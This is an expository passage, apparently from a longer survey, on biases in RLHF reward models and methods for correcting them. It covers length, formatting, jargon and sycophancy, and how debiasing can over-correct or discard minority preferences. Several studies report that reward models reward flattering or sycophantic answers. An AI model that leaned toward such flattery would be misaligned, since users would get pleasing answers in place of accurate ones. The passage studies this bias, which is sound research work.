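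The researchers used the rate at which people chose the exaggerated version as the target for a good reward model, rather than assuming a target of 50%. They also measured miscalibration, the share of pairs on which a model's choice differed from that of the human majority.

On average across the five features, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a strong reward model liked them (+0.36). But the features differed widely. Models chose the structured version in 89.5 per cent of pairs, but the reward models disagreed with people in only about 15 per cent. People must therefore have chosen structure in roughly three-quarters of the pairs or more, so the bias was less severe than the 89.5 per cent makes it look. For vagueness and jargon, the disagreement was above 50 per cent.

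Matching people's overall rate of choosing sycophantic responses is not enough. The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but disagreed with them on about 40 per cent of pairs. The models may have given agreement about the right weight on average but rewarded it in the wrong conversations.

To reduce the excess, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response showed the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these new pairs, mixed with ordinary ones. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and RewardBench scores changed little. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy.

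The researchers attribute these two increases to over-correction, because the original models had not favoured structure or sycophancy more than people did. The increases are small for a test with 100 pairs per feature, but the explanation is plausible because the response with the feature loses in every new pair, so training always pushes the feature's weight down, even when it was already right.

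Human choices are also an imperfect target. If $u$ is the weight that the judges themselves give a feature, the excess has two parts:

$$w - v = (w - u) + (u - v).$$

Bharadwaj and colleagues measure the first part, which is how much the reward model exaggerates the judges' preference. The second part is the judges' own bias, which a reward model would still have even if it matched hurried judges perfectly.

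### Penalizing information about a named attribute

Other methods aim for no influence at all. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, present DIR, which penalizes information about an attribute that the designer names, whereas the information bottleneck penalizes all information about a response. For length, it works as follows:

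1. The reward model computes an internal summary of each response, and the program takes the difference $\Delta h$ between the two.
2. A small classifier $q$ learns to guess from $\Delta h$ which response is longer. Call the correct answer $b$.
3. The reward model learns to predict the preference labels while making the classifier's guesses uninformative.

Its objective is

$$\min\; \mathcal{L}(r) + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(b \mid \Delta h)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(b' \mid \Delta h)\big]\Big),$$

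where $b'$ is the answer for a randomly chosen pair. The bracket is zero when the classifier does no better on the right answer than on a random one.

Requiring a reward model's scores to carry no information about length is stricter than requiring the model to give length no weight. Accuracy and length are correlated in the numerical example, so scores based only on accuracy would still carry about 0.09 bits of information about which response was longer. Removing that information would require making the model less sensitive to accuracy.

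Li and colleagues also tested DIR on formatting. They added artificial pairs to a set of 71,600 preference pairs. In each artificial pair, a response with bold type or a list beat the same response without it. These pairs made up 0.7 and 1.4 per cent of the training pairs. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred bold type in 89.0 per cent of test pairs and lists in 92.5 per cent. When the researchers removed the format-biased pairs, these figures fell to 49.0 and 52.5 per cent, but accuracy on the four parts of RewardBench fell by 3.7 to 7.6 points.

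Li and colleagues conclude that simply filtering out biased pairs damages what a reward model learns. Their result is only weak evidence that the model lost a genuine preference for formatting, because the added pairs were artificial and few. DIR brought the formatting preferences to 51.2 and 52.0 per cent and scored higher than the ordinary model on three of the four parts. On the other part, it scored 93.0 per cent, compared with 98.3 for the ordinary model.

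The researchers treat 50 per cent as ideal, whereas participants in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study clearly preferred structured answers. The materials differed, but a developer who used both papers would have two different targets for lists.

### Corrections that go past balance

A simpler correction subtracts a fixed amount from a response's score for each character it contains. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested a penalty of 0.001 points per character on two public reward models. Each model scored five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest. With GRM, a model with two billion parameters, the higher-scoring response was the longer one in 54.85 per cent of pairs before the penalty and 25.65 per cent after it.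 The penalty had turned a slight preference for long answers into a strong preference for short ones. With FsfairX, the figure fell from 63.19 to 41.11 per cent.

A language model trained on GRM's penalized choices wrote answers 28 per cent shorter than one trained on GRM's original choices, and 20 per cent shorter than it did before this training. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 47.47 to 40.18 per cent, but its length-corrected win rate rose from 37.53 to 44.49 per cent. Whether the penalty helped depends on whether length counts in an answer's favour.

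Shinoda and colleagues propose a gentler method. They find the neurons whose activity tracks one of five measured features, including length, exclamation marks and bold type, and fix each neuron at its median value. After they applied this to GRM, the longer response won 51.71 per cent of pairs, and both win rates rose, to 50.13 and 41.89 per cent. With FsfairX, the longer response won about as often as before, probably because the method edited far fewer neurons there. The researchers chose the number of neurons by testing settings on 500 examples from RewardBench, so that benchmark's labels determined how much the method corrected.

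RM-Bench helps show how far a correction has gone. In its Easy part the better response is the more elaborately styled one, and in its Hard part it is the plainer one, so a reward model that ignored style should do about equally well on both. The regression method in the table estimates the typical score at each length and subtracts it.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
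| Llama 3.1 with DIR | λ = 1 | 88.9 | 47.9 |
| Llama 3.1 with DIR | λ = 10 | 74.9 | 64.4 |
| GRM | None | 86.7 | 45.7 |
| GRM | Regression on length | 69.5 | 67.0 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4 | 59.6 |
| FsfairX | Regression on length | 59.6 | 80.1 |

The regression left GRM roughly balanced between plain and elaborate responses but made FsfairX favour plainer ones. FsfairX's overall accuracy stayed at 71.3 per cent because the gains and losses cancelled. Li and colleagues call DIR's stronger setting an over-correction because accuracy on RewardBench dropped, and they use λ = 1 in their main experiments. On RM-Bench, however, the stronger setting corrected too little, and the model still favoured elaborate style.

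### As much correction as accuracy permits

*BiasReducer* has an explicit rule for the amount. It covers seven named attributes, including length, formatting, hedging and sycophancy. For each one, it finds a direction $C$ in the reward model's internal representation that varies with the attribute, and edits the weights $w_r$ of the last layer:

$$w(\lambda) = w_r - \lambda\,\frac{w_r^{\top}C}{C^{\top}C}\,C$$

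Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes the score's linear correlation with the measured attribute, and a larger $\lambda$ overcorrects. The method picks the candidate $\lambda$ that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on 13,172 held-out preference pairs by more than two percentage points.

This rule finds the largest correction that only slightly reduces the reward model's predictive accuracy, and that correction may not be the right one. Suppose an edit in the numerical example changes only the weight on length. The model predicts 85 per cent of choices correctly as long as length outweighs accuracy. If the weight on length falls below 1.10, accuracy decides every case where the two conflict, and the model predicts only 75 per cent correctly, a larger drop than the rule allows. The rule therefore sets the weight just above 1.10, whether the true weight is 0 or 1.73.

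Now suppose length is the weaker predictor, with a weight of 1.10 against 1.73 for accuracy. Accuracy then decides every pair, and the weight on length can fall almost to −1.73 without changing any prediction. If the list of candidates extends that far, the rule would choose a heavy penalty on length even if people genuinely wanted some length. Real features vary by degrees, so lowering the weight would reduce predictive accuracy sooner, but the rule would still protect weak preferences least.

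The tests could not detect this kind of harm well. Two of the three benchmarks contain only pairs in which the longer or more heavily styled response lost. The researchers built one of these from real votes, and a model that always chose the shorter response would score 100 per cent on it.

The policy optimization results are more reassuring. When the researchers trained a small Qwen model against RM-Mistral-7B, its answers grew from 274 to 331 words with the original score, but only to 285 with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality at 4.29 out of 10 with the original score and 4.53 with the edited one. With a small Llama model, the edited score led to shorter answers of about the same quality. The shorter answers seem to have lost little of value, at least by Claude's ratings.

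### What generic priors do to the weight

These methods all specify the feature, but it is still hard to determine how much weight it should have. A generic prior includes less information about the feature. Suppose again that the true weight on length is 1.00 and the learned weight is 1.73.

The penalty on the size of weights can bring the weight on length down to 1.00, with $\lambda$ at about 0.10. But in the example it lowers both weights by the same amount, so the weight on accuracy falls from 1.10 to 0.36. With the normally distributed differences used above, the model then ranks 15.4 per cent of pairs wrongly, compared with 8.5 per cent without the penalty. The information bottleneck does not specifically favour a length weight of 1.00 either, because recording which response is longer takes the same number of bits whatever weight the score gives it.

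Methods that rely on agreement between sources tend to either keep a partly genuine feature at full weight or drop it entirely. If careful annotators give length a weight of 1.00 and hurried ones give it 1.73, invariant risk minimization tends to discard length. If all the annotators are equally hurried, it keeps the full 1.73. Taking the smallest weight from any source would work only if the weight in at least one source happened to be no higher than the feature deserves.

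Policy optimization can show where more length stops helping, if someone judges the responses along the way. When developers add ties between equally accurate responses, the weight on length depends on how many they add. A share of 30 per cent brought that weight to 0.97 in the earlier calculation, but the preference pairs don't show that 30 per cent is the right share. A careful judge can help set the weight by marking ties between responses where a difference in length makes up for a difference in accuracy.

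The amount can also come from a direct measurement. If careful readers choose the longer of two equally accurate responses with probability $p$, the Bradley–Terry model gives

$$v = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A rate of 73 per cent corresponds to a weight of 1.00, and the hurried judges' rate of 85 per cent corresponds to 1.73. With 100 such pairs, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.2, accurate enough to show that removing length would be a mistake. But someone has to name length to build the pairs, and trivia questions and legal memoranda would need separate measurements. If readers also differ from one another, even a precise average may suit few of them.

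## Whose preferences do generic priors discard?

An average can hide a preference that a few people hold strongly. Suppose 100 annotators compare pairs in which one response gives some figures in a table and the other gives them in plain sentences. Ninety of the annotators don't mind either way and choose at random. The other ten use screen readers, which read text aloud, and choose the plain version 95 per cent of the time. If everyone judges the same number of pairs, the plain version wins

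$$0.9 \times 0.50 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.545,$$

or 54.5 per cent of the time.

In the pooled data, plain text carries about 0.006 bits of information about the label, compared with 0.71 bits among the ten annotators. A reward model given each annotator's group would gain an average of 0.071 bits from plain text, about twelve times as much as a model without that information. The Bradley–Terry weight on plain text is 0.18 in the pooled data and 2.94 for the ten annotators alone.

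Plain text won 54.5 per cent of 10,000 pairs, which is very unlikely to be luck, since an irrelevant feature would typically win between 49.5 and 50.5 per cent. A generic prior discards plain text because it predicts few choices across the whole group, not because the evidence for the preference is weak.

### A few people, or two opposed groups

Preferences can also cancel out. Suppose half the annotators choose the longer response 85 per cent of the time and the other half choose the shorter one 85 per cent of the time. Each response then wins half the pooled comparisons, and even ordinary training gives length no weight. The table shows what happens to each preference:

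| Method | Ten in 100 want plain text | Half want long answers, half want short ones |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the size of weights | Drops plain text if λ is above 0.045 | Drops length at any λ |
| Information bottleneck | Drops plain text if each bit costs more than 0.006 | Drops length at any price |
| IRM, with each group as an environment | Drops plain text (best weights 0 and 2.94) | Drops length (best weights 1.73 and −1.73) |
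| Keeping only features that every annotator uses | Drops plain text | Keeps length, but a single score trained on the pooled labels gives it no weight |
| Ties from randomly chosen annotators | Lowers the weight, because nine in ten annotators see a tie | Has no weight to lower |
| Policy optimization at $t = 1$ | Raises plain responses from 50 to 54.5 per cent | Leaves length unchanged |

In the numerical example, compression drops the plain-text feature at a far lower penalty than it needs to drop accuracy or length. Keeping only shared features, as in the theorem by Ng and colleagues, also excludes plain text, because it is not a shared feature.

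A spurious feature that varies by source can produce the same data. Suppose all judges care only about accuracy, but the more accurate language model is wordy in one source and terse in the other. The longer response could win 85 per cent of the time in the first source and 15 per cent in the second, as it does with the two opposed groups. The ten annotators might also have worked on a batch in which the better language model happened to avoid tables. Discarding the feature would then be right, but they would have made the same choices as ten people who need plain text.

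### Removing a feature that everyone calls spurious

Even when everyone agrees that a feature is spurious, removing it can harm some groups. Khani and Liang (2020) prove this in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* for linear regression with fewer training examples than features. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and Khani and Liang assume that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

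One of their examples has three genuine features, and the target is $2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3$. The spurious feature is $s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$, so it adds no information to the genuine features. The only training example has $z = (1, 0, 0)$, so $s = 1$ and the target is 2.

| Model | Learned weights on $z_1, z_2, z_3$ | Learned weight on $s$ | Effective weights on $z_1, z_2, z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without $s$ | 2, 0, 0 | – | 2, 0, 0 |
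| With $s$ | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2, 2, −2 |
| True target | – | – | 2, 2, 2 |

The model with $s$ splits the weight between $z_1$ and $s$ because $1^2 + 1^2$ is smaller than $2^2$. Its weight on $s$ happens to give it the right weight on $z_2$ but a badly wrong weight on $z_3$. Removing $s$ therefore harms a group whose members differ mainly in $z_2$ and helps one whose members differ mainly in $z_3$.

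For the general result, let $t$ and $b$ be the parts of the true weights behind the target and the spurious feature that the training data leave undetermined. Let $w$ be the learned weight on the spurious feature, and $\Sigma$ the matrix of average products of the genuine features within a group. Khani and Liang's condition is equivalent to saying that removal raises the group's squared error exactly when

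$$w^2\, b^{\top}\Sigma\, b \;<\; 2w\, b^{\top}\Sigma\, t.$$

Only $\Sigma$ differs between groups, so the same removal can help one group and harm another. In the example, if $z_2$ and $z_3$ are uncorrelated with mean zero, removal harms groups where the variance of $z_2$ is more than three times that of $z_3$. Khani and Liang also prove that balancing the data so that the spurious feature is independent of the target does not guarantee that removal will help.

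In a second example, dropping one of two spurious features raises the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1. *Reward Bias Substitution* later described the same kind of shift in reward models.

To test the effect on real images, Khani and Liang trained a small neural network on 1,000 photographs of celebrities. It had to predict whether each person was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature:

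| People in the photographs | Share (%) | Accuracy with earrings as an input (%) | Accuracy without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 |

The smallest group gained the most here, so removing a spurious feature does not always harm minorities. The people who lost were those for whom earrings had been a reliable sign.

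In a test of toxic comment detection, hiding words such as "gay" from the classifier raised its accuracy by 19 points on harmless comments containing "gay" but lowered it by 40 points on toxic ones. The classifier wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments that mentioned gay people, but it also missed more of the abuse aimed at them.

These groups consist of examples, not people with different preferences, and someone had already named each spurious feature. In another test, which used pairs of handwritten digits, the differences also shrank as the training set grew. Reward models train on far more data, but a small group of people may still supply few examples of what it needs.

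### Hidden context

In the example with 100 annotators, the reward model's input does not include who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. It can be the annotator's identity, the instructions she followed or a lapse of attention.

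They imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including this information inconveniences 80 per cent of users by one point and benefits the rest by 20 points. The average net benefit is then 3.2 points per user, but answers that include the information win only 20 per cent of comparisons.

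The choices record which answer each person prefers, but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Assuming that developers compare every pair of responses equally often, they show that an ordinary reward model instead ranks responses by

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b),$$

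where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of responses and $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons in which $a$ beats $b$. This is a version of the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often they beat the others. One of its known weaknesses is that voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, so annotators could too.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' method learns a distribution of scores for each response, instead of one number. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and they measure how much of the variation the responses themselves explain:

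$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

"Distributional Preference Learning" tests its method on HH-RLHF, where some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The method estimates a range of scores for each response and calculates r², the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the responses' average scores. A low r² suggests that the labels depend on hidden context, meaning factors missing from the data. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for both together. The method therefore detected the conflict even though nobody had specified it. It would not show whether a low r² came from different values, different instructions or careless judging, because all of these count as hidden context.

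The researchers then ranked responses cautiously, using a score near the bottom of the distribution. When they did this with another version of the method, the reward model ranked a harmful response above a refusal 13.4 per cent of the time on prompts designed to elicit harm, compared with 25.1 per cent for an ordinary reward model.

The same caution could work against the ten annotators who use screen readers. Suppose plain text adds 2.94 points for them and nothing for anyone else. The gain then has a mean of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.88. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation has its first percentile at −1.76, so a cautious ranking would penalize plain text even though nobody dislikes it.

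### A separate reward model for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward model must serve some groups badly when their preferences differ. Their lower bound on a group's loss grows as its preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks. They propose to learn a reward model $r_u$ for each group $u$ and then optimize the policy for whichever group is worst off:

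$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

A program can find the groups by assigning each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retraining each reward model on its annotators' labels, and repeating both steps. The developer has to record which annotator made each choice and decide how many groups to look for, but doesn't have to name the features on which the groups differ.

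GPT-4 played the annotators in Chakraborty and colleagues' larger experiments. As one group came to outnumber the other, a single reward model became steadily worse at predicting the minority's choices:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority (%) | Accuracy for the minority (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 |
| 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 |
| 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 |
| 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 |

They then compared policies on 50 prompts. The MaxMin reward models appear to have been trained on equally large groups, so the fairest comparison is with a single reward model trained on the same even split. On three datasets, the group that served as the minority in the other runs preferred the MaxMin policy to the original language model in 60.0, 56.0 and 55.6 per cent of comparisons. It preferred the policy trained with a single reward model to the original in 52.0, 54.0 and 52.6 per cent. The other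 group's rates were also slightly higher with MaxMin.

MaxMin still works less well for small minorities, because a reward model trained on few labels is inaccurate. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated a smaller experiment in which the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. MaxMin brought the two groups close to parity only when the minority share reached about 20 per cent. The ten annotators in 100 would fall well below that.

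Mukherjee and colleagues instead learn a set of traits from everyone's labels and estimate separately how much each group values each trait, so a small group needs only enough labels to set its own weights. Their method raised win rates by up to 20 per cent over MaxMin. Unlike a method that keeps only shared features, it can preserve a trait that only one group values, but its analysis assumes that the developer knows who belongs to which group.

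Separate reward models also help when preferences are opposed. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters: a third wanted concise answers, a third detailed ones and a third technical ones. A pooled reward model correctly predicted 46.9 per cent of choices, and separate ones predicted 67.9 per cent. This is weak evidence about real people, since the researchers programmed the disagreement, but it shows how little a pooled model can learn from opposed preferences.

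A single policy still has to choose one answer. It can satisfy the screen-reader users without making the answer worse for the other 90 annotators, who don't mind. But if half the users want long answers and half want short ones, a policy that can't tell them apart can give each group what it wants only about half the time.

### What researchers have measured

Searches of work from 2025 and 2026 found no measurement of whether debiased or robust reward models serve particular groups of annotators better or worse than ordinary reward models do. Debiasing studies usually break down results by other factors. Shinoda and colleagues, for example, report accuracy separately for pairs in which the preferred response is longer and pairs in which it is shorter, which does not show which annotators preferred the longer or shorter responses.

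When Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected for length, jargon and vagueness together, the models chose the response with more jargon just over 23 per cent of the time, down from 47.5 per cent and close to the human rate of 20.9 per cent. Specialists might want more jargon than that and beginners less, so a model could match the overall rate and still serve either group worse.

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) tested ordinary reward models and found statistically significant differences in average scores between demographic groups in every one. The two models that ranked highest on RewardBench had smaller differences than the others, so models that perform better in general may also be fairer.

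Differences in average scores could partly reflect differences in the responses. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) rules this out by scoring the same response under two prompts that differ only in a demographic attribute. The reward model gave systematically higher scores when the prompt described someone as white or male. Race and gender also predicted reward models' scores for images in *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026). A developer would want to remove these patterns, so preserving everything in the labels is also unsafe.

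### When a minority pattern should not count

Some minority choices are mistakes. If 90 annotators always chose the table and ten always chose plain text, the pooled labels would look like those of 100 people who all prefer tables but click the wrong button 10 per cent of the time. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. But annotators labelled that dataset by two criteria, so some of the apparent noise could be disagreement between the criteria.

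*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that labels range from stable preferences to choices that reflect no preference. Giving every unusual pattern its own reward model would therefore preserve many accidental ones, and could also preserve prejudice. If ten annotators consistently marked down answers that quoted women as experts, MaxMin could treat them as a group the policy should satisfy. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

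A shared standard may also be the right target. If ten annotators believe a false claim about a medicine, a developer should not train a model to repeat it to them. People may agree more widely than the examples here suggest. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked ten people to judge each of its social situations. Their support for actions that expressed particular traits was consistent across the recorded demographic groups, although the paper recommends testing a wider range of cultures.

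On other questions, more than one answer can be right. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of Malaysia's independence, which some date to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses as acceptable or not, with three people judging three responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79 per cent of prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the responses.

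That figure is less informative than it looks, because participants accepted 65 per cent of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would have met the same test. Chua and colleagues make a more persuasive conceptual point, that a method that keeps only the winning response cannot distinguish bad losing responses from acceptable ones.

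### What a developer would have to know about the groups

Recording who made each choice would let a developer separate most noise from stable preferences. If each of the 100 annotators judged 20 pairs, someone choosing at random would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of picking plain text 17 or more times, while each of the ten who prefer plain text would have a 98 per cent chance. The developer could identify the ten fairly reliably, but only after deciding to look at plain text or grouping annotators by their choices.

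A stable preference can reflect either a need or a prejudice. To tell which, the developer would have to know why the ten people chose as they did, for example that they use screen readers, and whether that is a good reason for the model to answer differently. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a proposal to preserve disagreement on questions of personal value, but someone still has to decide which questions those are.

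One training method requires this decision explicitly. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, ask the designer to divide information about people into sensitive attributes, which should not influence the reward model, and an unrestricted attribute, which may. In their example of an educational chatbot, gender is sensitive, but age is unrestricted because advice can reasonably depend on it. One version of their constraint limits the difference between any two sensitive groups $i$ and $j$ among people with the same unrestricted attribute $k$:

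$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[p \mid S=i, U=k] - \mathbb{E}[p \mid S=j, U=k]\,\big| \le \mu$$

Here $p$ is the probability the reward model assigns to the recorded choice, $S$ is the sensitive attribute, $U$ is the unrestricted one, and $\mu$ is the largest difference the designer will accept.

Choi and colleagues prove that training can meet such limits approximately. Part of the remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples from the smallest group, so it is about ten times as large when that group has 100 examples as when it has 10,000.

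The designer has to choose the attributes, and that choice determines which differences between people count as spurious. To protect the preference for plain text, someone would have to record who uses a screen reader and classify that attribute as unrestricted. If they classified it as sensitive, the training method would treat the difference as unfair.
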